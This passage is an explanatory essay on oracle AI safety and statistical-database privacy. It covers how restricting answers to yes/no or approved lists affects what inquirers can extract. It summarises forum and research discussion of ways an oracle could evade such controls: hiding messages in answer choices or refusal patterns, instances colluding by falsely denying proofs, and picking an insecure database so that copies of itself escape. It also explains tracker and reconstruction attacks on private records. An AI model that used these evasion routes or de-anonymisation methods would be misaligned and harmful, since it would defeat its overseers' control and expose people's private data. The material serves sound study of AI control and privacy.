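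Several facts linked the two sets. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) note in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that a fatty acid in fish oil can make the blood less viscous, and that doctors had reported abnormally viscous blood in Raynaud's patients. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a software tool for biomedical discovery, adds that patients' red blood cells were less flexible than usual and that fish oil made such cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* reports that platelet clumping tended to be high in patients and that fish oil reduces it.

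Each article resembles an answer to a narrow question. One group of researchers had asked what fish oil does to blood, and another had asked what is unusual about the blood of Raynaud's patients, but neither had asked whether fish oil treats Raynaud's.

Unlike the nurse's conclusion, Swanson's doesn't follow from its premises. Thick blood might be a result of the disease or have little to do with the attacks, in which case thinning it would do no good. Swanson and Smalheiser say that combining two literatures draws attention to a connection that may be worth investigating, but doesn't prove it. In another of their cases, clinical evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin may protect people against Alzheimer's disease, while the indirect links they found suggested that it could make patients' thinking worse. Only further research could decide between them.

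A trial of fish oil soon followed. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports on 32 patients who took twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which. The researchers cooled the patients' hands and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil and one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit.

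Swanson cited the trial as support for his method, but the support is modest. The groups were small, and the hypothesis held for only one form of the disease. The trial also tested whether fish oil helps, not whether it helps by thinning the blood.

Step 4 of the combination argument covers conclusions that follow from the answers, but in Swanson's case the articles only made a conclusion plausible enough to test. Hintikka's logic doesn't capture this weaker support, since a statement either follows from the premises or it doesn't. In practice, a good lead may be all an inquirer needs. For example, a nurse who had narrowed the drill down to two days could keep both free.

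### Knowing what to ask

One objection to Swanson's success is that he picked 59 articles out of a medical literature of millions, and an inquirer who doesn't know where to look will not be so fortunate. Swanson and Smalheiser themselves acknowledge that the number of possible connections grows far faster than the number of publications. The database they searched held eight million records in 1996, which makes about 32 trillion pairs, nearly all of them worthless.

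Later attempts to repeat the discovery by computer support this. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that started from Raynaud's and ranked everything that shared connections with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and fell to 1,512th with a more refined measure. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes a program that did better, using only records from before Swanson's discovery. It found 1,852 concepts that might link Raynaud's to fish oil, of which 148 were useful, and it placed fish oil 141st. Filtering out unpromising links raised fish oil to 80th, which still left 79 candidates ahead of it, a lot to test in clinical trials.

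A similar problem arises in the logic. In one of Hamami's examples, the inquirer learns that r is true if p is true and q is false, and sensibly asks whether p is true and whether q is false. The sources can't answer either question, so the inquiry fails, although other questions to the same sources would have settled r.

Hamami also gives a procedure that can't fail. The inquirer lists every possible combination of the facts and asks each source whether each one is true. With n sources and k facts, this takes at most n · 2ᵏ + 1 questions. For one source and twenty facts, the limit is over a million. So in principle an inquirer can do without good judgement, but few could ask that many questions.

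How much comfort should an operator take from this? It depends on what the inquirer is looking for. Swanson and Smalheiser's software, Arrowsmith, has two separate functions. One starts from a single subject, such as a disease, and suggests others that might bear on it. The other starts from two subjects that the user already suspects of a connection, and lists the words that article titles on both have in common. The second task is much easier, because the user knows both ends of the chain and lacks only the middle. (It isn't clear which kind of search led Swanson to fish oil. *EpiphaNet* describes him working outwards from Raynaud's, while the paper that ranked fish oil 1,025th says he didn't proceed that way.)

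The nurse's task was of the easier kind because she already knew that there would be a drill, that it would fall on one of five days, and what a drill requires. With most secrets, the people who want them can already say what they want to know. The difficulty of finding the right questions protects well against discoveries that nobody was looking for, but rather weakly against someone with a particular target.

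### Seeing what follows

Even an inquirer who has asked all the right questions may miss a conclusion, because people overlook much of what their own premises imply, and logic doesn't determine how long they take to notice it.

One of Hintikka's favourite examples was *Silver Blaze*, the Sherlock Holmes story about a stolen racehorse. Inspector Gregory could have known as easily as Holmes that there was a watchdog in the stables and that it made no noise on the night of the theft. Only Holmes connects this with the common knowledge that a trained watchdog keeps quiet for people it is used to. The midnight visitor was therefore someone the dog knew well, not the stranger Gregory suspects. In the early version of the model, which Hintikka developed with the philosopher Merrill Hintikka, the Inquirer has a limited range of attention and is penalised for moves that burden the memory. The later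 version dropped these penalties, which made the theorems simpler and the Inquirer less like a person.

In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a tireless machine that searches systematically will find a proof of C if C follows from the premises. If C doesn't follow, the search may run forever, and no general method can tell in advance which case applies. The formula T ∪ A ⊢ C therefore sets an upper limit on what an inquirer could conclude, and most inquirers will conclude much less.

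This is a fair objection to step 5 as a statement about everyone, since the step is true of some inquirers and false of others. But an operator who relies on the objection is assuming that no inquirer will draw the conclusion. If a thousand people can question the oracle, only one of them has to draw it, and that person can tell the rest. It is also hard to predict who that will be. Swanson and Smalheiser write that recognising a meaningful connection takes a high level of expertise in the subject. Yet Swanson, as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* points out, was a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training. Software further reduces the skill needed, because a program can list shared terms that a person might miss.

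### Whose conclusion is it?

A defender of oracles might accept all this and still deny that the result was an effect of the oracle. The oracle said where the fire officer would be. The nurse knew what a drill needs, chose the questions and did the reasoning, so the defender would credit the conclusion to her and not to the oracle.

The operator needs to know what would have happened without the oracle, and can find that out without settling whether the nurse deserves the credit, though perhaps she does. The test is to compare what she could conclude with and without the oracle, keeping everything else the same, including her intelligence. Without the oracle, she has only T, which allows any of the five days. If the days are equally likely, she has a one in five chance of guessing correctly. With the oracle, she knows that it is Thursday. Her skill is the same in both cases, so it can't account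 for the difference. The oracle's contribution is the set of conclusions that follow from T ∪ A but not from T.

The comparison can also show that the oracle made no difference to what the nurse could conclude. Suppose the fire officer's rota and the theatre schedule both hang on a noticeboard outside the canteen, where the nurse could have read them at lunch and worked out the day. The noticeboard counts as background knowledge, so T already implies Thursday and the answers add nothing to it. An operator who counted only what the nurse knew when she sat down at the terminal would overstate the oracle's effect.

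The fish oil case is harder to judge. Swanson's hypothesis did depend on combining two sets of articles, because his argument needs both. It is less certain that researchers needed his hypothesis to test the treatment. Those who ran the trial explained their interest in fish oil partly by its effect on how blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, which is a different reason from blood viscosity. Someone might well have tested the treatment without combining the articles, in which case combining them led to the conclusion sooner than it would otherwise have been reached.

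## Does it help to allow only "yes", "no" or an approved list of answers?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom remark in *Thinking inside the box* that people can break a complex question into yes-or-no ones. The yes–no theorem supports this in principle, but its proof relies on hindsight. In practice, the effect of restricting answers to "yes" and "no" depends on how many questions an inquirer needs and whether a method exists for finding them.

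### Counting answers

One yes-or-no answer can distinguish two possibilities, two answers can distinguish four, and k answers can distinguish up to 2ᵏ. Ten answers are enough to pick one option from 1,024, and thirty-three are enough to pick one person from the eight billion alive. Engineers call the amount of information in one yes-or-no answer a bit.

An inquirer reaches this limit only by choosing questions that split the remaining possibilities roughly in half. A manager who counts free beds by asking "Is it one?", "Is it two?" and so on will need 42 questions to reach 42, while halving the range takes at most seven. *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes (Hadzilacos, 2025), discusses a salesman who wants the cheapest round trip through several cities. If the trip could cost anything up to a million dollars, asking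 whether one exists within a given budget and raising that budget one dollar at a time might take a million questions, while halving the range takes twenty.

The same arithmetic applies to longer lists of permitted answers. If the list has m entries, k answers can distinguish up to mᵏ possibilities. Three answers from a list of twelve ward names are enough to identify one of a thousand things, which would take ten "yes" or "no" answers. Shortening the list therefore slows how quickly someone can get information, but they can still get all of it if they are allowed to keep asking.

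### Building a whole solution from "yes" and "no"

So far the inquirer has only been looking for a number or a name. A plan has many parts that must fit together, so it is less obvious that anyone could get one from an oracle that gives only one-word answers.

Suppose the hospital manager has to decide which of three nurses will work on Saturday night. Either Anna or Ben must be there. Anna is new, so she can work only if Carla does. Ben and Carla take turns looking after their children, so they can't both work. If a, b and c stand for "Anna works", "Ben works" and "Carla works", the rules are

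(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

Finding values of a, b and c that make a formula like this true is called the satisfiability problem. The manager's oracle will say only whether a solution exists. She asks four questions:

1. Is there any rota that obeys the rules? "Yes."
2. Is there one in which Anna works? "Yes." The manager writes Anna down.
3. Is there one in which Anna and Ben both work? "No." Ben stays at home.
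4. Is there one in which Anna works, Ben doesn't, and Carla does? "Yes."

She now has a complete rota (a true, b false, c true), although the oracle never gave her one. With n nurses she would need n + 1 questions. A monthly rota for thirty nurses has 900 entries, so it would take 901 questions, even though the number of conceivable rotas has 271 digits.

Computer scientists call this a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns the search for a solution into a series of decisions about whether one exists. Hadzilacos proves that it works for satisfiability, where the inquirer builds the solution "literally bit-by-bit". Similar reductions exist for all NP-complete problems, a large family that includes many scheduling, packing and routing problems. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no one knows a quick way to find one in every case.

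The method also finds the best of several solutions. Say the manager wants to run as many operations as possible at the same time, but some pairs of operations need the same equipment. She first asks whether two can run together, then three, then four, until the oracle answers "no". Once she knows the largest number, she goes through the operations one by one and asks whether she could still reach that number without this one. If the answer is "yes", she drops the operation, and otherwise she keeps it. The operations she keeps are her full list for the day.

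One exception is the question "Can 91 be written as a product of two smaller whole numbers?" Computers can answer yes-or-no questions of this kind quickly, even for enormous numbers. But as Hadzilacos points out, much of cryptography depends on the assumption that nobody can find the two factors when the number is very large. If that assumption is right, the "yes" must be nearly useless for finding them. Slightly different questions do reveal the factors. If the inquirer may ask whether 91 has a factor from 2 to 5 ("no"), then whether it has one from 6 to 7 ("yes"), and then whether 6 is a factor ("no"), the factors must be 7 and 13. These questions also have one-word answers, so only a limit on the questions could keep the factors secret.

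### Resetting the oracle and fixing the questions

Resetting the oracle after each answer wouldn't have hindered the manager, because the method uses only her own notes. Her fourth question, about a rota with Anna on duty and Ben at home, already contained everything that mattered from the first three. An oracle with no memory of the conversation could answer it equally well, and she could have put each of the four questions to a different oracle.

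Making her submit all her questions before she sees any answers is more effective, because she then can't build one answer into the next question. She might ask whether any permissible rota includes Anna, whether any includes Ben, and whether any includes Carla. The oracle would truthfully answer "yes" each time, because the rules permit two rotas, Anna with Carla and Ben alone. If she called in all three nurses based on these answers, she would break the rule about Ben and Carla.

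To be sure of having the right follow-up question whatever the answers, she would have to submit every question the method might require. That means eight questions for three nurses and 2ⁿ for n nurses. For twenty nurses she would need more than a million questions, compared with 21 if she could ask one question at a time.

Fixing the questions in advance also protects her from the oracle, since a manipulative system can't use one answer to influence what she asks next. But she can still write questions in advance whose answers are bound to be consistent with each other. She could ask, "In the permissible rota that comes first in alphabetical order, does Anna work?", and then ask the same about Ben and Carla, because all three questions concern one particular rota. The nurse who was looking for the fire drill didn't need to adapt her questions either, and could have handed in all ten on Monday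 morning.

Fixing the questions in advance helps most when the operator reads the whole list before the oracle answers any of it. Ten yes-or-no questions have at most 1,024 patterns of answers, few enough for the operator to have a computer work out what each pattern would reveal. This analysis is only as good as the operator's guess about what the inquirer already knows, but it lets the operator judge the answers together. The operator can't do this when questions arrive one at a time, because there is no complete list to check.

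### Spelling out a plan

Some people conclude that a yes-or-no oracle is no safer than one that can write any text. Any text or computer program can be stored as a string of bits, each a one or a zero, so in principle an inquirer can ask for it one bit at a time. spenser n, a commenter on LessWrong, imagines a bad actor who tells the oracle that the goal is a program for taking over the world, asks, "Is the first bit 1?", and continues bit by bit until the program is complete. The commenter calls the example contrived but thinks it shows that the restriction adds no real safety.

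Another participant in the discussion wondered why anyone would ask such a question, let alone repeatedly, and thought it would be easy to prevent. This is a reasonable reply for ordinary users. A page of 2,000 characters, at the usual eight bits each, would take 16,000 questions, or about 44 hours without a break at one question every ten seconds. An operator who looked at the record and found someone asking about bit 4,017 would also know at once that something was wrong.

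The reply works less well against someone who is patient or can program. Software can send 16,000 questions automatically, and the questions needn't look suspicious. The manager extracted a complete plan by asking about nurses, and an operator reading the record could not have told that she was reconstructing it bit by bit.

Neither side mentions that the bad actor's question, "Is the first bit 1?", assumes there is one particular program to ask about. If many programs would do the job, an oracle that is reset after every answer might base each answer on a different program, and a string that mixes their bits would probably be gibberish. The bad actor can fix this as the manager does, by including the digits found so far: "Is there a program that does this and begins with 10110?" The question then needs a definite standard for what counts as "doing this". The manager had one, because anybody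 can check a rota against three rules. Someone who wants to take over the world has no such test, and must rely on the oracle to apply the same standard to all 16,000 questions.

So the forum argument is right that any plan can pass through a yes-or-no channel. How practical this is depends on the length of the plan and on how exactly the inquirer can define it. (The same fact has respectable uses. Arbital's *Safe AI from question-answering* describes a helpful agent that takes every decision by putting a yes-or-no question to an oracle, since a long series of such decisions can express any message.)

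### Messages nobody asked for

A bad actor could extract a plan from the oracle through a long series of "yes" or "no" answers. The system could also have a plan of its own and hide it in a similar series of answers to innocent questions. The number of answers limits how much the bad actor can extract, but how much the system can hide depends on how much choice it has over those answers. If every question has exactly one correct answer and the system always has to give it, even a million answers leave it no room for a message of its own.

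The reduction that gets around a limit on the length of answers also takes the choice of solution away from the system. If the manager had asked for a permissible rota, the oracle could have given her either Anna and Carla or Ben alone, and a scheming oracle could have picked whichever suited it. Her four questions left an honest oracle no such choice. She reached Anna and Carla because she began by asking whether each nurse could work. If she had asked whether each could stay at home, the same honest oracle would have led her to Ben alone.

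In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to turn this restriction into a safety measure. He imagines a system that is far cleverer than its owners and hostile to them, but cares most about being released into a place where it can do no harm, rather than destroyed. The owners want it to prove a theorem, but they are afraid to read anything it writes, because even a valid proof might contain a hidden threat or an attempt at persuasion. They therefore have an automatic filter check the proof and tell them only whether it is valid. The filter always reports after exactly ten minutes, so that the system can't send signals through the timing of the report.

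The owners first ask for a proof one symbol long, then two, and so on, using a fresh system for each question. When a system succeeds, they ask whether there is a proof of that length beginning with 0, then whether there is one beginning with 00 or 01, and continue to the end. This takes about two questions per bit. They end up with the shortest proof, or the first in order if several are equally short, and no system has influenced which proof that is.

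Christiano also mentions a much faster version that would need about eighty questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. One round of halving finds the proof's length, and another finds how many random extra conditions to impose so that only one proof meets them all. Eighty yes-or-no answers are far too few to spell out such a proof, so the filter finally has to let the proof itself through. The system still can't choose which proof to give, because only one can pass the filter by then.

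The filter rules out a false "yes", because it gives that answer only when a system produces a valid proof, but it can't detect a false "no". If the manager's oracle had wrongly denied that Anna could work, the remaining questions would have led the manager to Ben alone. That is a perfectly good rota, so she would never have noticed that the oracle had chosen it. Christiano expected the threat of destruction to prevent such lies. Readers objected that the systems might cooperate without communicating, each working out what the others would do. One after another, they could deny having short proofs and accept destruction, until the owners reached a longer proof that contained a message. Christiano replied that a system concerned above all with its own fate would gain nothing from this sacrifice, but conceded that nobody knew how to prove that the system wouldn't sacrifice itself. A later note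 in the post says that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

A system that may decline to answer can also send a message through its pattern of refusals, even if the answers it gives are faultless. A reader made this point in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a 2024 forum post about getting useful work from an untrustworthy oracle. The system can choose whether to answer each question, so eight thousand questions would let it send about a kilobyte, or roughly half a page of text. The reader thought this might possibly be enough to conquer the world. A kilobyte is an upper limit, because the system would have to foresee the questions and find someone who recognised the pattern.

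### Why bits don't measure effects

Gwern, another commenter on the post, describes a case that suggests an operator can't measure danger by adding up the bits in an oracle's answers. Researchers ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan has to include a database. Two products would do equally well, but one comes with a default password that people often forget to change. The oracle chooses that one, and this single choice is enough: the researchers forget to change the password, outsiders get into the database, and within a day thousands of people have copies of the oracle.

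A third reader answered that this oracle had more than one bit of freedom, because it also chose where in the plan to use that bit. A system with only one bit would have to choose between two complete plans that it hadn't designed for the purpose, and the database might be the same in both. This corrects the count, but danger still can't be measured in bits, because the inquirer may well ask directly about the one choice that matters. A one-word answer to "Should we evacuate the building?" has larger effects than a long report on the car park.

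A short answer can still be valuable. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers an oracle that says only whether a given computer program will ever stop running, and asks which program people should write to learn the most from the reply. For example, a program could check the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. The oracle's answer would then tell people whether every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes.

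### The approved list

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose its answers from an approved list. Even in the worst case that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, where some message would lead people to release the oracle, it can't send that message unless it is on the list. An operator who wants to allow more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit every message shorter than that. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate this length, which is a good reason to begin with a list that a person can read.

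The list says what the oracle may answer, but not what the question is. The reward supplies the rest. Suppose the hospital's list contains its twelve wards, and the manager wants to know which will have the most free beds next week. Following a formula that Armstrong and O'Rourke use for companies on a stock exchange, she could set the reward at

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of entries and r(o) is the position that the named ward turns out to occupy. The oracle gets 1 if it names the ward with the most free beds, 0 if it names the one with the fewest, and 9/11 if it names the one that comes third.

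Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this one is rewarded for answers that people read, so its answer can change the result. If the manager sends new patients to whichever ward the oracle names, that ward will fill up and may no longer have the most free beds. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer remains the best after people hear it. "Which ward will be warmest on Saturday?" probably qualifies. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, because the oracle then controls the outcome.

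For some questions, there is no obvious way to score the oracle's answer. If a funder asks which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, and then funds only the one the oracle names, there is no other project to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second project, chosen at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This judgement can be entirely subjective. The method makes short answers useful for more than simple forecasts, but the funder has to pay for an extra project.

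Nobody could read a list of every possible design for a drug or a machine. *How to safely use an optimizer* describes a way to approve answers at random, without reading them. The operator picks a random rule that gives each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1, and accepts only answers numbered 0, about one in m. The oracle must choose from those. Suppose that a billion designs would do the job and that a thousand of them are traps. If m is a million, about a thousand usable designs remain on the list, and the chance that any trap remains is at most one in a thousand.

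The calculation is sound if traps are that rare, and if the operator can choose a number m much larger than the number of traps but smaller than the number of usable designs. The post's author believes that truly dangerous designs must be extremely rare because they are hard to make, but Gwern's database suggests that some dangers are common. A cunning oracle could also claim to find nothing on the list until the operator lost patience and lowered m, which would let more traps through. The author warns against this and suggests comparing the answers of different oracles.

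### Safe answers, unsafe pairs

Answers that are safe individually may be unsafe in combination. Each of the ten digits is harmless, for example, but four of them in the right order may open a hospital's drug cupboard. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's notation, the safety of every answer in a list L doesn't imply the safety of every pair in L × L, the set of all ordered pairs of answers. The number of sequences to check also grows quickly with their length. A list of 32 answers gives 1,024 pairs, 32,768 sequences of three, and more than a million sequences of four.

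Armstrong and O'Rourke are mainly concerned that an oracle could smuggle out a dangerous message in its answers. Suppose the operator is confident that no five-bit message can do harm, which allows a list of 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. If the operator asks one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, and nobody can judge the first half until the second arrives, the two oracles could collude. Each would deliver half of a dangerous message, and both would escape once someone read the whole. Rewarding each oracle only for its own answer doesn't prevent this, because escape would bring both more reward than an honest reply.

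Their remedy is to check the first half of the answer before asking for the second. Suppose the hospital stores 1,024 blood samples in 32 racks of 32, and one sample is contaminated. The first oracle names a rack. The laboratory mixes a drop from each sample in that rack and tests the mixture. If the test is positive, the first oracle was right, so the operator rewards it, shuts it down, and only then asks a second oracle for the position in the rack. Because the first oracle gets its reward before the second one answers, it has no reason to choose a rack except to be right.

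Many questions don't divide so neatly. You usually can't test the first two digits of a combination lock's code without the others. The manager's rota falls in between. She can check the finished rota in seconds, which will generally reveal any false "yes" given along the way. But she can check the "no" about Anna and Ben only by working through the possibilities herself, which is easy for three nurses and close to impossible for 900 entries.

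Checking that each part of an answer is correct also doesn't stop an inquirer who plans to misuse the whole. If a thief asks for the code to a drug cupboard one digit at a time, verifying each digit only ensures that the thief gets the right code.

### What short answers achieve

Restricting answers in this way helps against a manipulative system. A bare "yes" contains no argument, and in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people were persuaded mostly by facts and arguments. Short answers also leave less room for a hidden message. If ten words in a paragraph each have an equally good synonym, a system can write 1,024 versions with the same meaning and use its choice among them to encode ten bits. If the operator requires digits, the answer "42" can be written only one way, so its wording can't carry a hidden message.

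Restricting the answers also makes them easier to check, without anyone having to judge whether a piece of prose is manipulative. An operator can read a short list once, before anyone uses the oracle, and a program can compare each answer with what later happened. The program can also put the same question to two oracles built by different teams and raise an alarm when their answers differ, which is much harder with two essays.

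Short answers mainly delay a determined inquirer, and the length of the delay depends on the size of the secret. If the operator allowed each person ten yes-or-no questions a day, one inquirer would need more than four years to get the page of 2,000 characters, though a group who pooled their answers could get it sooner. Many of the things people want to keep private are far smaller than a page. A diagnosis may be a single bit, and a date within the next year is fewer than nine bits. Under that limit, the nurse could have asked all ten questions in one day.

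## What happened when databases tried to answer only safe questions?

Long before anyone proposed an oracle AI, statisticians ran simpler systems that only answered questions. A statistical database holds a record for each person and gives out counts, totals and averages for groups, but its operator has to keep individual records secret. A census office, for example, will tell anyone how many people in a town are over 80, but not how old a particular neighbour is. Such a database has no goals, so it won't try to manipulate its users. If a secret gets out, it's because someone combined true answers, so these databases are a good test of the combination argument. Researchers have studied them since the 1970s.

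Denning and Schlörer explain in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even a harmless-looking statistic contains traces of the records behind it, and that someone who correlates enough statistics can work out what a record contains.

### One salary from two totals

Suppose a hospital department has 50 staff and a payroll database that gives only totals. A user asks what all 50 earn together and gets $2,200,000. She then asks for the total for everyone who joined before March and gets $2,154,000. She knows that only one person has joined since then, so the newcomer must earn $46,000. She never asks for the newcomer's pay, and each total covers at least 49 people.

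The obvious remedy is to refuse questions about small groups. The operator must also refuse questions about very large groups, because subtracting the total for 49 people from the total for 50 reveals the figure for one person. If the database has n records and the smallest permitted group has k members, the largest can have n − k. With 50 staff and k set at 5, the inquirer may ask only about groups of 5 to 45, so the operator refuses both of her questions.

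### The tracker

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that this rule hardly helps. The inquirer chooses a group of middling size, which they call a tracker. Here the nurses will do. She asks for four totals:

1. What do the nurses earn? $1,200,000.
2. What do the staff who aren't nurses earn? $1,000,000.
3. What do the nurses and anyone who has joined since March earn? $1,200,000.
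4. What do the staff who aren't nurses and anyone who has joined since March earn? $1,046,000.

The four groups have 30, 20, 30 and 21 members, so the operator permits every question. The first two totals include each person once. The last two include the newcomer twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the first pair from the second therefore leaves the newcomer's salary, $46,000. In symbols,

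q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T),

where q is the total for a group, C is the group the inquirer may not ask about, and T is the tracker. She doesn't need to know whether the newcomer is a nurse.

Any group with between 2k and n − 2k members can serve as a tracker, so in this example a group of 10 to 40 staff would work. The same tracker works for everyone in the database, because the inquirer can replace "joined since March" with any other description that fits only one person. An earlier method by Jan Schlörer required a new tracker for each target.

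Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues proved that one must exist if the database has at least 4k records and these fall into at least 2k + 1 distinguishable classes. For the payroll, eleven classes would be enough. The variety that makes a database interesting to statisticians therefore also makes a tracker more likely. Denning and colleagues also cite a calculation by Schlörer that, if each category's values are equally common, more than 99% of the possible groups are often trackers, so an inquirer can find one by guessing.

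Raising k doesn't solve the problem. Once k exceeds a quarter of n, no single tracker of this kind exists, but a pair of trackers can work until k exceeds a third of n. With 50 staff, the operator would have to refuse questions about any group smaller than 17 or larger than 33 to rule out both methods. Trackers aimed at one person would usually still exist, and the database would be of little use to anyone with an honest question. Denning and colleagues concluded that an operator can't promise both exact statistics for any group and complete secrecy for every record.

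### Checking each question against the earlier ones

The rule about group size fails because it applies to each question separately. In *Secure Databases*, Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979) found the same fault in the access controls of their day, which did not depend on earlier answers. Under query auditing, the operator keeps a history of answers and refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal someone's record.

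Payroll totals are fairly easy to audit. Each answer is an equation in 50 unknown salaries, and the auditor checks whether adding and subtracting these equations can isolate one salary. The inquirer's first three questions pass this check, but the fourth fails because subtracting the second answer from the fourth would give the newcomer's salary.

Auditing becomes much harder when inquirers can ask other kinds of question. Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that auditing can take more computation than is feasible. If the query language is rich enough, there may be no general procedure for deciding whether even two questions allow a subtraction of this kind. Two descriptions that look unrelated may pick out almost the same people. An oracle that accepts questions in ordinary English would presumably be even harder to audit.

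A refusal can also reveal the information the auditor is meant to protect. Suppose someone asks for the highest salary among three surgeons, Lee, Malik and Novak, and gets $300,000. They then ask for the higher of Lee's and Malik's salaries. If the answer is $300,000 again, the auditor allows it because it doesn't reveal exactly what Novak earns. If the answer is lower, Novak must earn $300,000, so the auditor refuses. But someone who knows the auditor's rule can infer Novak's salary from the refusal.

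The auditor can avoid this by deciding without looking at the true answer, and refusing whenever any possible answer would reveal too much. The inquirer learns nothing from such a refusal because they could have predicted it. However, the auditor must then always refuse the second question about the surgeons, even when the true answer would have been harmless. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method that avoids refusals that reveal information for several kinds of question, including totals, maximums and minimums.

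Auditing also fails when users pool their answers. If one colleague asks the second payroll question and another asks the fourth, an auditor who keeps a separate history for each person has no reason to refuse either. Keeping a single history for everyone prevents this, but then the first colleague's question stops everyone else from ever getting an answer to the fourth. Even a shared history omits what people learn elsewhere. Someone who already knows four salaries in a group of five can work out the fifth from one permitted total.

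### How inaccurate do the answers have to be?

A database operator who doesn't want to refuse questions can instead add small errors to the answers. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that the errors must be large to protect the data.

Suppose a database covers n patients, and dᵢ is 1 if patient i has a certain infection and 0 if not. An inquirer may name any set S of patients and ask how many of them are infected. The true answer is A(S) = Σ dᵢ, added up over the patients in S. The operator gives a reply r(S) that may be wrong by at most E:

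|r(S) − A(S)| ≤ E.

The theorem is that if every reply is within E of the true count, an inquirer who receives a reply for every possible set of patients can reconstruct the whole list of infections with at most 4E mistakes. With 1,000 patients and an error of at most 5 in each reply, the inquirer will be right about at least 980 patients.

In the proof, the inquirer considers every possible list of infections and discards any that differs from some reply by more than E. The true list is never discarded, so at least one list remains, and the inquirer picks any that remains. For the set of all healthy patients, the true count is zero, so the reply is at most E. The chosen list's count for that set is within E of the reply, so the list wrongly marks at most 2E healthy patients as infected. By the same reasoning, it misses at most 2E infected patients. The inquirer doesn't need to know which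 patients are healthy, because the chosen list was checked against the replies for every set.

A group of 1,000 patients has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, too many for anyone to ask about each one. But Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs only about n(log n)² randomly chosen questions for n patients, provided the errors in the answers are always much smaller than √n. Later researchers reduced the number of questions to a fixed multiple of n. Dwork (2011) reports in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that such an attack can succeed even if more than a fifth of the answers are wildly wrong.

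The threshold of √n matters because statistics from a sample already have errors of about that size. If a hospital draws 10,000 patients at random from a large population in which half the people are infected, the number of infected patients will typically differ from 5,000 by about 50. Researchers want the errors added for secrecy to be smaller than this, so that they hardly affect a study. The theorem shows that answering that many questions so accurately exposes nearly every record. Dwork and Roth call the general principle the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery: too many answers that are too accurate will destroy privacy. But errors smaller than the sampling error can be enough to protect privacy if the number of questions stays well below the number of records. This is possible with very large databases, where nobody may have time to ask as many questions as there are records.

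### Rebuilding a census

The United States Census Bureau tested whether individual records could be reconstructed from its own published statistics. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, some of which have only one resident. To protect people, the bureau had swapped some households' records between places before it added up the tables. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct individual records showing each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 70% of blocks, with 97 million residents, an attacker could verify from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record matched the bureau's swapped file when ages were grouped into 38 ranges.

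These records have no names, so an attacker would have to match them with another source to identify anyone. A neighbour would be least likely to guess the race and ethnicity of people who differ from the most common group on their block. Abowd and colleagues found that in the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer both for 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

Critics dispute how much such attacks reveal. In response to an earlier claim that the bureau's researchers could identify 179 million people, Muralidhar (2022) showed in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions are possible, each assigning different identities to the records. This is a serious objection to any claim based on one reconstruction among many, but it is weaker for the 97 million people in blocks where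 the attacker can check the result.

Nobody had to choose clever questions for this attack. The bureau had decided what to publish, and an attacker only had to combine it.

### Differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork explains why no useful database can achieve this. Suppose Alan Turing's height is a secret, but someone knows that he is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out his height from a database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women, even though Turing isn't in it.

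Differential privacy, which Dwork helped to develop, makes a narrower promise. It guarantees that the answers would have been almost equally likely if any one person's record had been missing. Let x and y be two databases that differ by one record, and let M be a method of answering that includes some randomness. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

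Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ O].

The operator chooses a number, ε, that limits the loss of privacy. If ε is 0.1, including a patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who was 50% sure that the patient was in the database could become at most 52.5% sure.

For a count, the operator can achieve this by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The noise has an average size of 1/ε, so with ε at 0.1, the answer will be wrong by 10 on average, whether the database covers a thousand patients or a million. For a total, the noise has to be scaled to the largest amount that one person can contribute. If nobody in the department earns more than $200,000 and ε is 1, the payroll total will be wrong by $200,000 on average. That is about 9% of the total, which may be tolerable in a rough budget, but subtracting one noisy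 total from another would tell the inquirer very little about the newcomer's $46,000.

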